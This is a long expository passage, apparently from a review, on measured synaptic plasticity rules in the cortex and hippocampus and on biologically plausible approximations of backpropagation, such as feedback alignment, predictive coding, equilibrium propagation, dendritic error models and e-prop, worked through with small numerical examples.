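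It also depends heavily on the calcium concentration of the fluid in the dish. Calcium entering the receiving neuron triggers the change, and Bi and Poo's fluid contained 3 millimoles of calcium per litre (mM), while the fluid around neurons in a living young rodent contains about 1.3 to 1.8 mM. Inglebert, Aljadeff and colleagues (2020) repeated the single-spike pairings in hippocampal slices at realistic levels. At 1.3 and 1.5 mM nothing changed, and at 1.8 mM the synapses weakened whichever neuron fired first. The classic curve reappeared only when the receiving neuron fired a burst of three or four spikes or when the pairings were repeated 5 to 10 times a second instead of once every three seconds.

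*Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (Inglebert and Debanne, 2021) collects experiments from many laboratories, including several that contradict one another at the same type of synapse. In layer 2/3 of the cortex, pairing bursts of five spikes strengthened synapses, weakened them or had no effect, depending on the spike rate within the burst. In living adult rats, pairing spikes with whisker movements weakened synapses fairly often, but the effect vanished within 5 to 10 minutes, and the pairing rarely strengthened them.

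The best evidence on how neocortical synapses change at realistic calcium levels has come from a simulation. In *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression*, a model of connections between layer 5 cells produced much smaller changes at 1.2 mM calcium than at laboratory levels, and it needed firing at 30 spikes a second or more to strengthen a synapse. The excitatory cells in the Potjans–Diesmann model average between about one and eight spikes a second. If the simulation is right, ordinary background firing in such a circuit would leave its synapses mostly unchanged, and learning would depend on occasional bursts. Under the textbook STDP rule, by contrast, every stray pair of spikes would change a weight.

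### Calcium as the common cause

The mixed results make more sense if spike timing matters only through its effect on calcium. In 1989 John Lisman proposed that a large rise in calcium activates enzymes that strengthen a synapse, while a moderate rise activates others that weaken it. Michael Graupner and Nicolas Brunel later turned this idea into a model that, with some details removed, reads

dw/dt = γ₊(1 − w)[c > θ₊] − γ₋w[c > θ₋].

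Here c is the calcium concentration in the receiving neuron near the synapse, w runs from 0 to 1, and each square bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold for weakening, θ₋, is lower than the threshold for strengthening, θ₊. Above θ₊ both processes run, but strengthening outweighs weakening because γ₊ is larger. Depending on how much calcium enters with each spike, the formula produces only weakening, the classic STDP curve, or only strengthening. It can also reproduce effects of firing rate. *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* reports that a calcium-based rule does not require precise spike timing.

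The amount of calcium can't be the whole explanation, though. Inglebert and Debanne cite an experiment in layer 2/3 in which the same rise in calcium sometimes strengthened synapses and sometimes weakened them, and another in which letting in more calcium made weakening easier. The calcium's source, its exact location and how long it lasts may all matter, and a point neuron represents none of them.

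### Rules with a third factor

All these rules depend on two neurons, and neither neuron has any information about whether the animal's behaviour turned out well. Neuromodulators can supply it. These are chemicals such as dopamine and noradrenaline, which a few small groups of cells release across wide areas of the brain. In a three-factor rule, activity at the synapse leaves an eligibility trace e, and the neuromodulator signal M turns whatever remains of the trace into a lasting change:

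de/dt = −e/τₑ + x y, dw/dt = η M e.

If τₑ is two seconds, 37 per cent of the trace is left when a reward arrives two seconds after the activity, and less than 1 per cent if it arrives after ten.

In 2014 Sho Yagishita and colleagues found that stimulated synapses in slices of mouse striatum grew only if dopamine arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds later. In 2015 Kaiwen He and colleagues found evidence for traces in cortex, with one trace for strengthening and a separate one for weakening. Different neuromodulators converted the two traces into lasting changes. Dopamine can also change the learning rule itself. Inglebert and Debanne review experiments in which it widened the time window for strengthening, reduced the number of spike pairs required, or turned weakening into strengthening. They suggest that neuromodulators, which a slice in a dish normally lacks, may allow ordinary firing to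 change synapses at realistic calcium levels.

A broadcast signal reaches neurons without distinguishing those that helped from those that did harm. "All the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal," Mark Harnett said in MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, calling this kind of learning inefficient. A network can still learn this way, but it needs repeated trials to determine which activity led to the reward. The e-prop algorithm, which trains artificial spiking networks, also uses eligibility traces but can give each neuron its own learning signal.

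### Learning from a single event

Hippocampal neurons can change much faster than any of these rules suggest. Many cells in CA1 are place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular spot. In *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, Bittner, Milstein and colleagues (2017) recorded from inside CA1 cells while mice ran on a treadmill. Sometimes a cell produced a plateau potential, a large, unusually long rise in voltage in its dendrites, with a burst of spikes. A single plateau could turn a silent cell into a place cell. The Transmitter's *How to teach this paper* explains that on later laps the cell's voltage rose slowly as the mouse approached the place, which suggests that the cell's inputs had become stronger.

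The strengthened inputs had arrived as much as several seconds before or after the plateau, so they had not caused it. In slices, five pairings of weak input with a plateau were enough to produce a large change. Behavioural-timescale plasticity, as the researchers named it, can be written as the overlap of two fading traces,

Δw = η ∫ e(t) p(t) dt,

where the input leaves e and the plateau leaves p. The receiving cell's ordinary spikes do not appear in the formula. Later work by Aaron Milstein and colleagues added a dependence on the starting weight, so that a plateau strengthens weak synapses and can weaken strong ones.

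Jeffrey Magee, whose laboratory discovered behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity, reviewed the evidence for it in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *A new type of neuroplasticity rewires the brain after a single experience* (2026) covers his review and another from *The Journal of Neuroscience*. That journal's *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity* (2025) treats the process as an alternative to the Hebbian framework. University of Chicago researchers found that non-Hebbian rules better explain how hippocampal activity keeps shifting as a mouse gets to know a place, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Memory Maps Constantly Evolve to Capture Changing Experiences*.

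It is still unclear how far this applies to the cortex. O'Reilly cites two 2025 studies that describe a similar mechanism in layer 5 pyramidal cells, but he notes that nobody has established which signal triggers it there. He also points to evidence that the changes in CA1 tend not to last. He thinks the mechanism quickly adapts a region's output cells to the current task, while a slower process builds the knowledge those cells use. If he is right, a simulated cortex would need both the fast mechanism and the slower process.

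### Different rules on different branches

The rule can also differ between a pyramidal cell's apical dendrite and the short dendrites around its body, called basal dendrites. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, followed individual synapses on both parts of layer 2/3 cells in the motor cortex of living mice as the animals learned a movement. Basal synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the cell fired, much as Hebb proposed. Apical synapses tended to strengthen if they were active together with nearby synapses on the same branch. In symbols, with n for the activity of the neighbours,

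Δw(basal) ∝ x y, Δw(apical) ∝ x n.

When the team then blocked the cells' spikes, strengthening fell at the basal synapses but not at the apical ones, which is good evidence that the two rules differ. Fear learning also affects the branches differently. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, found that after mice learned to associate a sound with something unpleasant, the uppermost dendrites of auditory cortex cells responded more to sound, but the basal dendrites did not.

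Takaki Komiyama told UC San Diego, in *Groundbreaking study uncovers how our brain learns*, that the motor cortex result "fundamentally changes" the understanding of credit assignment. The result shows that one cell can use two learning rules at once, but not how the two together improve the movement. A more immediate problem for anyone building a simulation is that a point neuron's synapses have no neighbours, so the neuron can't use the apical rule unless the program at least sorts its synapses into groups.

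### Teaching signals for individual neurons

If broadcasting one signal to all neurons is inefficient, the cortex would learn better with a separate signal for each neuron. This is hard to test because researchers rarely know whether a given neuron should become more or less active for the animal to improve. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by deciding themselves which neurons should become more active and which less. The study, from Harnett's laboratory, appeared in *Nature* in February 2026.

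The team chose eight to ten layer 5 neurons in the retrosplenial cortex of each of six mice and divided them into two groups. A computer rotated a striped pattern on a screen according to the difference in activity between the groups, and the mouse got a sugary reward when the pattern reached a target angle. Activity in the first group therefore turned the pattern towards the target, while activity in the second turned it away. The mice improved over days, mainly by reducing activity in the second group.

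The team recorded calcium signals near each neuron's cell body and far out along its apical dendrite. The two signals usually rose together, so the team used the cell-body signal to predict the dendritic signal, then subtracted the prediction from the measured value. This difference was larger in the helpful neurons while the pattern was moving towards the target, and larger in the harmful neurons while it was moving away. All six mice showed this contrast, which a single broadcast signal could not produce. When the team activated inhibitory cells in layer 1 that suppress the apical dendrites, the contrast disappeared and the mice failed to learn normally.

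The signals are faint. Using the dendritic differences across a whole group of neurons, a decoder predicted with 57 per cent accuracy whether a trial would succeed, against 50 per cent by chance. Activating the layer 1 cells also reduced the neurons' overall activity, so the failure to learn may have had a cause other than the loss of a teaching signal. The team did not measure synapses. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the dendritic activity might be part of the neurons' ongoing computation rather than an instruction to change weights, and they have not identified its source. The experiment is strong evidence that neurons receive individual information about error, but weaker evidence that their synapses use it.

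### A rule that responds to change

O'Reilly's theory of the neocortex requires synapses to respond to the difference between activity during a prediction and activity during the outcome that follows. The rule is

Δw = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻,

with a minus for the prediction and a plus for the outcome. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested it in slices of hippocampus from mice 16 to 18 days old. They stimulated the incoming axons for 200 milliseconds, at 25 or 50 pulses a second in each half, and at the same time injected a low or high current into the receiving neuron to match. Each neuron received one of four patterns ten times, with pauses of 400 milliseconds.

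If low activity counts as 1 and high activity as 2, the formula gives 4 − 1 = 3 for a rise, −3 for a fall and 0 for steady activity at either level. Hebb's rule predicts the most strengthening for steady high activity. The table shows the average response 30 to 35 minutes later as a multiple of its starting size, with the standard error.

| Pattern (pulses per second) | Neurons | Response afterwards | Predicted change |
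|---|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 | 12 | 1.42 ± 0.15 | stronger |
| 50, then 25 | 18 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | weaker |
| 25 throughout | 12 | 1.12 ± 0.15 | none |
| 50 throughout | 11 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | none |

The contrast between the rise and the fall is the most convincing result, because both patterns contain the same number of pulses and differ only in their order. The evidence on steady activity is weaker. The theory holds only if steady fast firing has a different effect from a rise, but the difference between 1.42 and 1.09 is only about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 11 or 12 neurons in each group, a moderate strengthening under steady firing could easily have gone undetected.

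The experimenters work at the University of California, Davis, and include O'Reilly, who was therefore testing his own theory. The Astera Institute, where he also works, and the US National Institutes of Health helped pay for the study. It came out as a preprint in June 2026, and no other laboratory appears to have published a repeat. A repeat would ideally use neocortex from adult animals, since the theory is about neocortex. It would also use less calcium, because Jang and colleagues used 2 mM, which is above the level at which Inglebert and colleagues saw the classic timing rule fail. Finally, it would vary the two neurons' activity separately. Their activity always rose and fell together in this experiment, so the results can't show whether the synapse responds to the product of the two, as the formula requires, or mainly to one of them.

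Jang and colleagues suggest a mechanism in which calcium activates two competing enzymes, CaMKII, which strengthens the synapse, and DAPK1, which weakens it. If CaMKII responds faster than DAPK1, the balance between them will depend on whether activity has recently risen or fallen. Jang and colleagues did not measure how fast the enzymes respond.

### Changes over hours and weeks

A synaptic change that lasts half an hour isn't necessarily a stored memory. *Memory Maintenance in Synapses with Calcium-Based Plasticity* examines how ordinary background activity erases earlier changes. Inglebert and Debanne report that in simulations of this kind, a change disappears within minutes at laboratory calcium levels and within about an hour at realistic levels. Some mechanism must therefore protect the changes that last for years.

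Part of the answer is consolidation. In brain slices, the strengthening caused by a brief burst of stimulation usually fades within a few hours, but after repeated bursts the neuron makes new proteins that stabilise the change. Uwe Frey and Richard Morris showed in 1997 that a weakly stimulated synapse can also use proteins made in response to strong stimulation elsewhere on the same neuron, even if the two stimulations are an hour or more apart. Whether a synapse keeps its new strength can therefore depend on events at other synapses, and none of the formulas above include this dependence.

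Neurons also adjust all their synapses together. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues silenced cultured cortical neurons for two days and found that their excitatory synapses had strengthened by roughly the same factor. A simple formula for this is

w ← w[1 + η(y* − ȳ)],

where ȳ is the neuron's average activity and y* a target level. Because it multiplies every weight by the same number, it preserves the relative strengths that learning has produced. Nobody knows the right target or speed for each type of cell.

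Sleep also affects synapses. Luisa de Vivo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the contact area of synapses in mouse cortex was about 18 per cent smaller after sleep than after time awake, which fits the idea that sleep scales synapses down. Guang Yang and colleagues found in 2014 that sleep after motor training helps new synapses form on particular branches. These findings could both be true, since the review *Remembering to Forget* links sleep to both consolidation and forgetting. But no accepted formula predicts which synapses a night's sleep will strengthen, shrink or remove.

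Learning also changes which neurons connect. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, tiny bumps on the dendrites that grow and disappear. Tjia, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Pyramidal Neurons in Different Cortical Layers Exhibit Distinct Dynamics and Plasticity*, found that spines in living mice turn over faster on layer 2/3 cells than on layer 5 cells, in both adolescents and adults. Early in learning, about a third of new spines appear in clusters, according to *Advances in two-photon imaging for monitoring neural activity in behaving mice*. Inhibitory synapses change too. Bhembre, Paolino and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-induced remodelling of inhibitory synapses in the motor cortex*, found larger clusters of a protein that marks inhibitory synapses after a single day of practice on a rotating rod. A model that starts from a fixed wiring table therefore needs rules for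 creating and deleting connections as well as for changing weights.

### What would settle the rules

No current method can follow a synapse completely through this process. Electron microscopy shows fine detail but destroys the tissue, so it can image each synapse only once. Comparing a trained animal with an untrained one doesn't solve this problem, because no synapse in one brain has an exact counterpart in the other. Light microscopy can image the same synapses in a living mouse for weeks, but it shows much less. The sensor used in *Local and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning* lights up when the sending neuron releases its transmitter, but it doesn't directly show how strongly the receiving neuron responds.

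The missing dataset would contain many records, each giving the starting strength of a synapse between two known types of cell, everything that reached the synapse over some period, and its strength afterwards. This would include the spikes on both sides, activity at neighbouring synapses and the neuromodulators present. The periods would have to range from seconds to weeks, and the measurements would have to be made in adult tissue at realistic calcium levels. Researchers could then fit a rule to half the records and test whether it predicts the rest, especially those from natural behaviour.

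Software for the fitting already exists. *Model based inference of synaptic plasticity rules* describes a method that represents an unknown rule as a polynomial or a small neural network and adjusts it until it reproduces recorded neural activity or behaviour. Collecting the data is harder. One option is to grow neurons from stem cells in small wells, stimulate them in a controlled way, then chemically fix them and measure the molecules at their synapses. Each well would need $10 to $30 of supplies and 15 to 60 minutes at a microscope, so each measurement might cost $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

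The largest uncertainty is how many measurements would be needed. If the cortex has 100 cell types, there are 10,000 possible pairings. Testing each pairing with every combination of ten firing patterns, five chemical conditions and four durations, and repeating every test 50 times, would take 100 million measurements. If the pairings fell into only 100 groups, each with a shared rule, one million measurements would be enough. Both figures are rough estimates, and nobody has run such a campaign.

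Automation might lower the cost of measuring how synapses change. *Engineering Neuronal Network Connectivity Through Precise and Scalable Electrical Modulation* describes a chip with a dense grid of electrodes that can strengthen or weaken connections in cultured rat cortex and measure the result without killing the cells. Some delays would remain however much was spent, because neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature. Cultured neurons also lack the layers, long-range inputs and sleep of a real brain, so any learning rule found in them would still need testing in living cortex. Simulating the molecules of a synapse instead would currently cost perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement.

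## How local rules could train a deep network

Even a complete list of measured plasticity rules would not explain why millions of separate synaptic changes add up to better behaviour. This is hardest to explain in a deep network, which has several layers of neurons between its input and its output, because most of its synapses are far from the output, where mistakes become visible. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) gives the example of a child who says the wrong name for a letter. The faulty connections may be in visual areas, speech areas or the areas between them, and learning has to correct the right ones. Most theories of how the cortex does this start from backpropagation.

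### Backpropagation on a chain of two connections

The smallest network that raises the problem is a chain of three neurons. Activity x in an input neuron passes through a weight w₁ to a hidden neuron h, and from there through a weight w₂ to an output neuron y. If the neurons simply multiply and pass on what they receive, then

h = w₁x and y = w₂h.

Let x be 1 and both weights 0.5. The hidden activity is then 0.5 and the output 0.25. If the target y* is 1, the error δᵧ = y* − y is 0.75. With the loss L = ½(y* − y)², calculus gives

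∂L/∂w₂ = −δᵧh = −0.375 and ∂L/∂w₁ = −δᵧw₂x = −0.375.

Gradient descent moves each weight against its derivative, so both weights should rise by 0.375 times the step size. With a step size of 0.1, both become 0.5375 and the output rises to 0.289. Repeating this update brings the output to the target.

Each update is the activity of the sending neuron multiplied by an error term for the receiving neuron. For the output neuron the error term is δᵧ. For the hidden neuron it is δₕ = w₂δᵧ = 0.375, which measures how much a small rise in h would reduce the loss. In a larger network, a hidden neuron j adds up the error terms of all the neurons k that it projects to, weighted by the connections between them:

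δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼδₖ,

where zⱼ is the neuron's total input and f′ the slope of its response, which is 1 in the chain. The computer starts at the output and works back one layer at a time.

### Why this looked impossible in a brain

The synapse at w₁ has direct access to x and h, the activity on its two sides, but the correct update also depends on δᵧ and w₂, which lie beyond the hidden neuron. In a chain of ten connections, the update to the first weight would depend on the strengths of the other nine.

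Francis Crick made an influential case against backpropagation as a theory of the brain in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989). Taken literally, the algorithm seemed to need information to travel rapidly back along an axon from each of its synapses, a difficulty Stephen Grossberg had already named the weight transport problem. Axons do carry molecules backwards, but Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues note in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016) that this transport is orders of magnitude slower than neural activity.

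A separate set of feedback connections could carry the error instead, but their weights would have to stay equal to the forward weights as those changed. Pairs of cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than expected by chance, but many pairs don't, and when they do, the two connections may differ in strength.

Backpropagation also computes the output, sends errors backwards and changes the weights in separate phases. Cortical neurons have no obvious pause between phases, and feedback that reaches the hidden neuron may change h itself, which would disturb both the output and the update to w₂. Errors can also be negative. If the target were 0, δᵧ would be −0.25, but a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. Spikes are a further problem because a neuron that either fires or doesn't has no smooth slope f′.

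A single broadcast signal, such as dopamine, would avoid these problems, but large networks learn slowly from it. Lillicrap and colleagues explain that each neuron's contribution gets harder to estimate as the number of neurons grows.

*An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2017) sets four requirements for a better theory. Neurons should compute only from the inputs they receive. Synapses should change according to the activity of the two neurons they join and, at most, a neuromodulator. The network should need little outside control, and its wiring should be plausible for neocortex.

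### Feedback through fixed random weights

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the feedback weights don't have to match. Their method, feedback alignment, sends the error through a connection b that starts at a random value and never changes:

Δw₁ ∝ bδᵧx and Δw₂ ∝ δᵧh.

With b = 0.8, the first update to w₁ is 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.6, where backpropagation gives 0.375. The update to w₂ is still 0.375. The change to w₁ is too large relative to the change to w₂, but it has the right sign, so the output improves. In a network with many neurons, the equivalent of having the right sign is a feedback signal that points within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would send.

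The random feedback weight could just as easily be −0.8. The first update to w₁ is then −0.6, and the output gets worse. If the steps are small, w₁ keeps falling until it passes zero and h becomes negative. The error is still positive, so the rule for w₂ now lowers w₂ until it is negative too. The output falls as low as −0.26 before this happens. Once both weights are negative, the output is positive, and it reaches the target when w₁ is about −1.46 and w₂ about −0.68. The feedback weight stays at −0.8 throughout, and w₂ ends up with the same sign.

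Lillicrap and colleagues found something similar in larger networks, where the angle between their teaching signal and backpropagation's began near 90 degrees and soon shrank, though never to zero. The method still worked when they randomly deleted half the forward and half the feedback connections, which left only a 25 per cent chance that two neurons were connected in both directions.

Learning with fixed feedback weights works less well as networks get deeper, according to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*. One remedy, which John Kolen and Jordan Pollack suggested in 1994, is to let the feedback weights learn too. If the forward weight w₂ and the feedback weight b always receive the same increment and both decay slightly, the difference between them disappears. If they start at 0.5 and 0.8 and decay by 1 per cent per step, the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.11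 after 100 steps and to 0.015 after 300. The rule is local because both increments can depend on the same two quantities, the error and the hidden activity.

Cortical anatomy suits feedback alignment, since feedback connections are plentiful and rarely mirror the forward ones exactly. But the theory doesn't specify which neurons compute the error. In its simplest simulations, feedback changes only the hidden neurons' synapses, not their firing, whereas feedback in real cortex often affects firing. Feedback alignment is therefore better understood as a solution to the weight transport problem than as a complete theory of cortical learning.

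### Neurons that signal errors

Predictive coding uses separate neurons to represent errors. Each value neuron, which represents something about the input, is paired with an error neuron that signals the difference between that value and the neighbouring layer's prediction of it. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard developed predictive coding in 1999 to explain responses in visual cortex, and Whittington and Bogacz showed in 2017 how the same kind of network could learn to produce a target output.

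In the chain, the simulation holds x at 1 and the output at its target of 1, and lets h move:

ε₁ = h − w₁x, ε₂ = y* − w₂h, dh/dt = −ε₁ + w₂ε₂.

At first h is 0.5, ε₁ is 0 and ε₂ is 0.75. The output error pushes h up, and ε₁ grows and pushes back. The two balance at h = 0.8, where ε₁ is 0.3 and ε₂ is 0.6. The weights then change in proportion to the activity on their two sides:

Δw₁ ∝ ε₁x = 0.3 and Δw₂ ∝ ε₂h = 0.48.

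The network needs no signal to control when it learns. When there is no target, the output can change freely, both errors settle to zero and the weights don't change.

The updates differ from backpropagation's because h moved before the weights did. Whittington and Bogacz showed that the difference shrinks when the output error has less influence on the rest of the network. If ε₂ counts for only a hundredth as much, h rises only to about 0.504, and the updates, multiplied by 100, are 0.374 and 0.377.

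The circuit evidence is mixed. Whittington and Bogacz's 2019 review cites recordings in which neurons in visual cortex respond more strongly when the scene doesn't match the animal's own movement, and human brain scans that show more activity after a surprise. But the model pairs each error neuron with one value neuron, and the review finds no evidence of one-to-one wiring in the neocortex. Signals also pass through an error neuron at every layer, so they cross about twice as many synapses to reach the output, which would make an animal slower to react. The model also uses w₂ in both directions, so it still needs matching weights or a process that makes them match.

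### Errors as changes over time

The same neurons could carry both activity and errors if they did so at different times. O'Reilly published an algorithm of this kind, GeneRec, in 1996. It uses two-way connections, so the output neuron in the chain also excites the hidden neuron, through a weight of 0.5.

In the prediction phase, the network receives only the input. The hidden neuron's activity, h, is 0.5 from the input plus half the output, y. The output is half of h, so the two settle at h = 0.67 and y = 0.33. In the outcome phase, the simulation sets y to 1, which raises h to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The increase of 0.33 in h equals the increase of 0.67 in y multiplied by the feedback weight, 0.5. Backpropagation computes the same product for the hidden neuron, but here it appears as an ordinary change in the neuron's firing.

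GeneRec multiplies the sending neuron's activity in the prediction phase by the change in the receiving neuron:

Δw = x⁻(y⁺ − y⁻),

where x and y now stand for any sending and receiving neuron. That gives 0.33 for w₁ and 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.44 for w₂. A symmetrical version is the rule x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻, which Jang and colleagues tested in brain slices. It gives 0.33 for w₁ and 1 − 0.22 = 0.78 for w₂. The feedback has changed the network's output, so the right comparison is with the exact gradient for the looped chain, 0.44 and 0.74. The rule moves both weights in the right direction but in slightly wrong proportions.

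Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, removes the discrepancy by nudging the output gently towards the target. With a nudge of strength 0.01, the output settles at 0.342 and h at 0.671. Applying the same rule to the two states and dividing by 0.01 gives 0.44 and 0.73. The match with the gradient becomes exact as the nudge approaches zero. However, the hidden neuron's activity changes by less than 1 per cent, which would be hard for a synapse to detect when cortical neurons fire only a few irregular spikes a second.

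Two-phase theories fit the many two-way connections in cortex and don't need special error cells. But the original form of equilibrium propagation assumes equal weights in the two directions, and all these methods need a way to distinguish prediction from outcome, because activity should weaken synapses during the prediction and strengthen them during the outcome. Whittington and Bogacz say it is unclear whether the brain has a signal to control this switch, but suggest that a rhythm such as the hippocampal theta oscillation could mark the phases.

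They also describe a version in which the output moves gradually towards the target and each synapse responds to how fast the receiving neuron's activity is changing. If h stays at 0.5 while y moves from 0.25 to 1, the changes to w₂ add up to 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The classic spike-timing curve would produce roughly this behaviour, but that curve tends to disappear at realistic calcium levels, so it supports the theory less than it once seemed to.

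### Errors in dendrites and bursts

Pyramidal cells can carry two signals at once, one near the cell body and one in the apical dendrite. In 2018 João Sacramento and colleagues proposed that the signal in the dendrite represents the error. In their model, local inhibitory neurons learn to predict and cancel the feedback that the dendrite receives from the next layer, so only unexpected feedback has an effect.

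Before the target appears in the chain, feedback from the output excites the hidden neuron's dendrite by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. An interneuron supplies 0.125 of inhibition, and the two cancel. When the output moves to 1, the excitation rises to 0.5 while the inhibition stays at 0.125. The difference, 0.375, is exactly the error term that backpropagation assigns to the hidden neuron. The synapse at w₁ can multiply this error by x, as long as the dendritic signal reaches the rest of the cell.

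If the dendritic signal also changes the neuron's firing, h rises towards 0.8, the interneuron follows it, and the remainder settles at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, the same value as in predictive coding. Whittington and Bogacz show that the two models have closely related equations. In the dendritic model, dendrites replace the separate error neurons.

The model fits a good deal of the anatomy. Feedback tends to reach apical dendrites, and Martinotti cells, inhibitory neurons that mostly belong to the SST class, receive input from nearby pyramidal cells and inhibit their apical dendrites. There is also some evidence that higher areas send feedback to inhibitory cells. In the model, however, each interneuron receives a one-to-one connection from a cell in the next layer and learns to imitate that cell's activity, and nobody has found such connections. The interneurons also work best if they learn before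 the rest of the network.

A more recent model, in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, also computes errors as excitation minus inhibition in the dendrite. Its wiring and learning rules stay within strict biological limits, and the dendrite influences both the cell's firing and its synapses.

The most direct support comes from Francioni and colleagues' finding that dendritic signals in mice differed according to whether a neuron helped or hindered the task. The difference remained among neurons whose cell bodies were equally active whether the error was rising or falling, so it did not just reflect the neurons' own firing. But the signals tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, not how large it was. Backpropagation needs the error's size, so the dendrites may be doing something related to it without computing the same quantity.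 The signals could come from higher cortical areas, neuromodulators or local circuits, and only some of these sources would fit Sacramento's model.

Errors in the dendrite still have to reach synapses elsewhere on the cell, and they have to reach earlier layers as well. Strong input to an apical dendrite can trigger a plateau potential, which makes the neuron fire a rapid burst of spikes. In 2021 Alexandre Payeur and colleagues built a theory on this. Each time the neuron becomes active, it fires either a single spike or a burst. The number of these events represents the neuron's ordinary activity, and the proportion that are bursts represents the error. A synapse changes in proportion to

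(bursts − usual proportion of bursts × events) × recent input.

Suppose 20 per cent of the hidden neuron's events are normally bursts, and each unit of error adds 20 percentage points to that share. An error of 0.375 raises the share to 27.5 per cent and strengthens w₁, while an error of −0.375 lowers it to 12.5 per cent and weakens w₁. The neuron can therefore signal a negative error without a negative firing rate.

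One axon can deliver both messages because some synapses respond mainly to the first spike of an event, while others get stronger over a rapid series of spikes and so respond mainly to bursts. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* points out that SST cells receive synapses of the second kind and might help to calculate the teaching signal. But burst counts are noisy. Distinguishing a burst proportion of 27.5 per cent from one of 20 per cent with reasonable confidence would take about 110 events, or 16 seconds for a neuron with seven events a second. Payeur's theory therefore relies on groups of neurons that carry the same message, and no one has yet shown that real synapses use the proportion of bursts in this way.

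### Learning over time

A cortical network has loops, so activity now may affect the output much later. The standard way to train such a network is backpropagation through time. The computer treats each time step as a separate layer, so one second simulated in one-millisecond steps becomes a network a thousand layers deep. It has to store the state of every neuron at every step and then send errors backwards through the whole record, which a brain is very unlikely to do.

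Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, found a way to rewrite the calculation so that it mostly runs forwards. Their method, e-prop, starts from an exact expression for the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight from neuron i to neuron j:

∂L/∂wⱼᵢ = Σₜ Mⱼ(t) eⱼᵢ(t).

Here Mⱼ is a learning signal for the receiving neuron, and eⱼᵢ is an eligibility trace at the synapse. For a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the trace is

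eⱼᵢ(t) = ψⱼ(t) x̄ᵢ(t − 1),

where x̄ᵢ is a fading record of the sending neuron's spikes, and ψⱼ is a smooth substitute for the missing slope of a spike. It is largest when the receiving neuron's voltage is near its threshold. The learning signal comes from the current errors at the output neurons k, each carried by its own feedback weight:

Mⱼ(t) = Σₖ bⱼₖ [yₖ(t) − yₖ*(t)].

The weight changes by −η Mⱼeⱼᵢ at each step. If the sending neuron fired 10 milliseconds ago and its record fades with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, x̄ᵢ is 0.61. With ψⱼ at 0.3, the trace eⱼᵢ is 0.3 × 0.61 = 0.18. If the chain's output is 0.25, its target is 1 and the feedback weight is 0.8, the learning signal Mⱼ is 0.8 × (0.25 − 1) = −0.6, so the weight rises by 0.11η.

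E-prop approximates the learning signal, Mⱼ. In the exact gradient, Mⱼ covers every effect of a spike from neuron j on the loss, including effects through other neurons that fire later. E-prop keeps only the spike's direct effect on the output. If neuron A influences the output solely by making neuron B fire 10 milliseconds later, the exact gradient includes that influence and e-prop omits it. E-prop still includes the effects of past activity on the neuron's own later state, because the trace records them.

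Bellec and colleagues demonstrated this with a virtual maze. The network received a series of cues on the left and right, and at the end of the track it had to turn towards the side with more cues. Each trial lasted 2.25 seconds. The cues ended after about one second, and the learning signal appeared only in the last 150 milliseconds, long after a 20-millisecond trace would have faded. The network could learn the task because some of its neurons adapted. The firing threshold of these neurons rose after each spike and recovered slowly, which left a slow component in the eligibility trace. Without adapting neurons, even full backpropagation through time failed. None of the neurons in the Potjans–Diesmann model adapt, so getting that circuit to learn across seconds would probably require changing them.

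The brain has some of what e-prop requires. Synapses have eligibility traces, and Bellec and colleagues cite evidence that dopamine signals differ between groups of target neurons. But e-prop works best with a separate signal for each neuron, which is more than dopamine is known to provide. Random feedback weights work well enough, so e-prop doesn't need weight transport.

Timing is another difficulty. Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025), in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, note that the original equations treat communication with the output neurons as instantaneous. With realistic delays, the learning signal arrives after the activity it refers to, so their program has to store past values and match them to the delayed signal. *On Biologically Plausible Learning in Continuous Time* (2025) finds that a synapse changes correctly only if its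 input and its error signal overlap in time. For a constant input lasting 50 milliseconds, learning weakens steadily as the error signal's delay increases, and fails as the delay approaches 50 milliseconds. Robust learning also requires plasticity to operate over a period 10 to 100 times as long as the stimulus, or half a second to five seconds here, which is about how long measured eligibility traces last.

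### O'Reilly's case for the thalamus

O'Reilly (2026) argues that his own theory, an elaboration of GeneRec, is the only one that meets all three of his requirements for an account of cortical learning. First, the theory must approximate a general-purpose algorithm that can scale to human-level intelligence, and he thinks backpropagation is the only candidate. Second, it must run on known circuits. Third, it must explain in detail how the chemistry of synapses carries out the algorithm.

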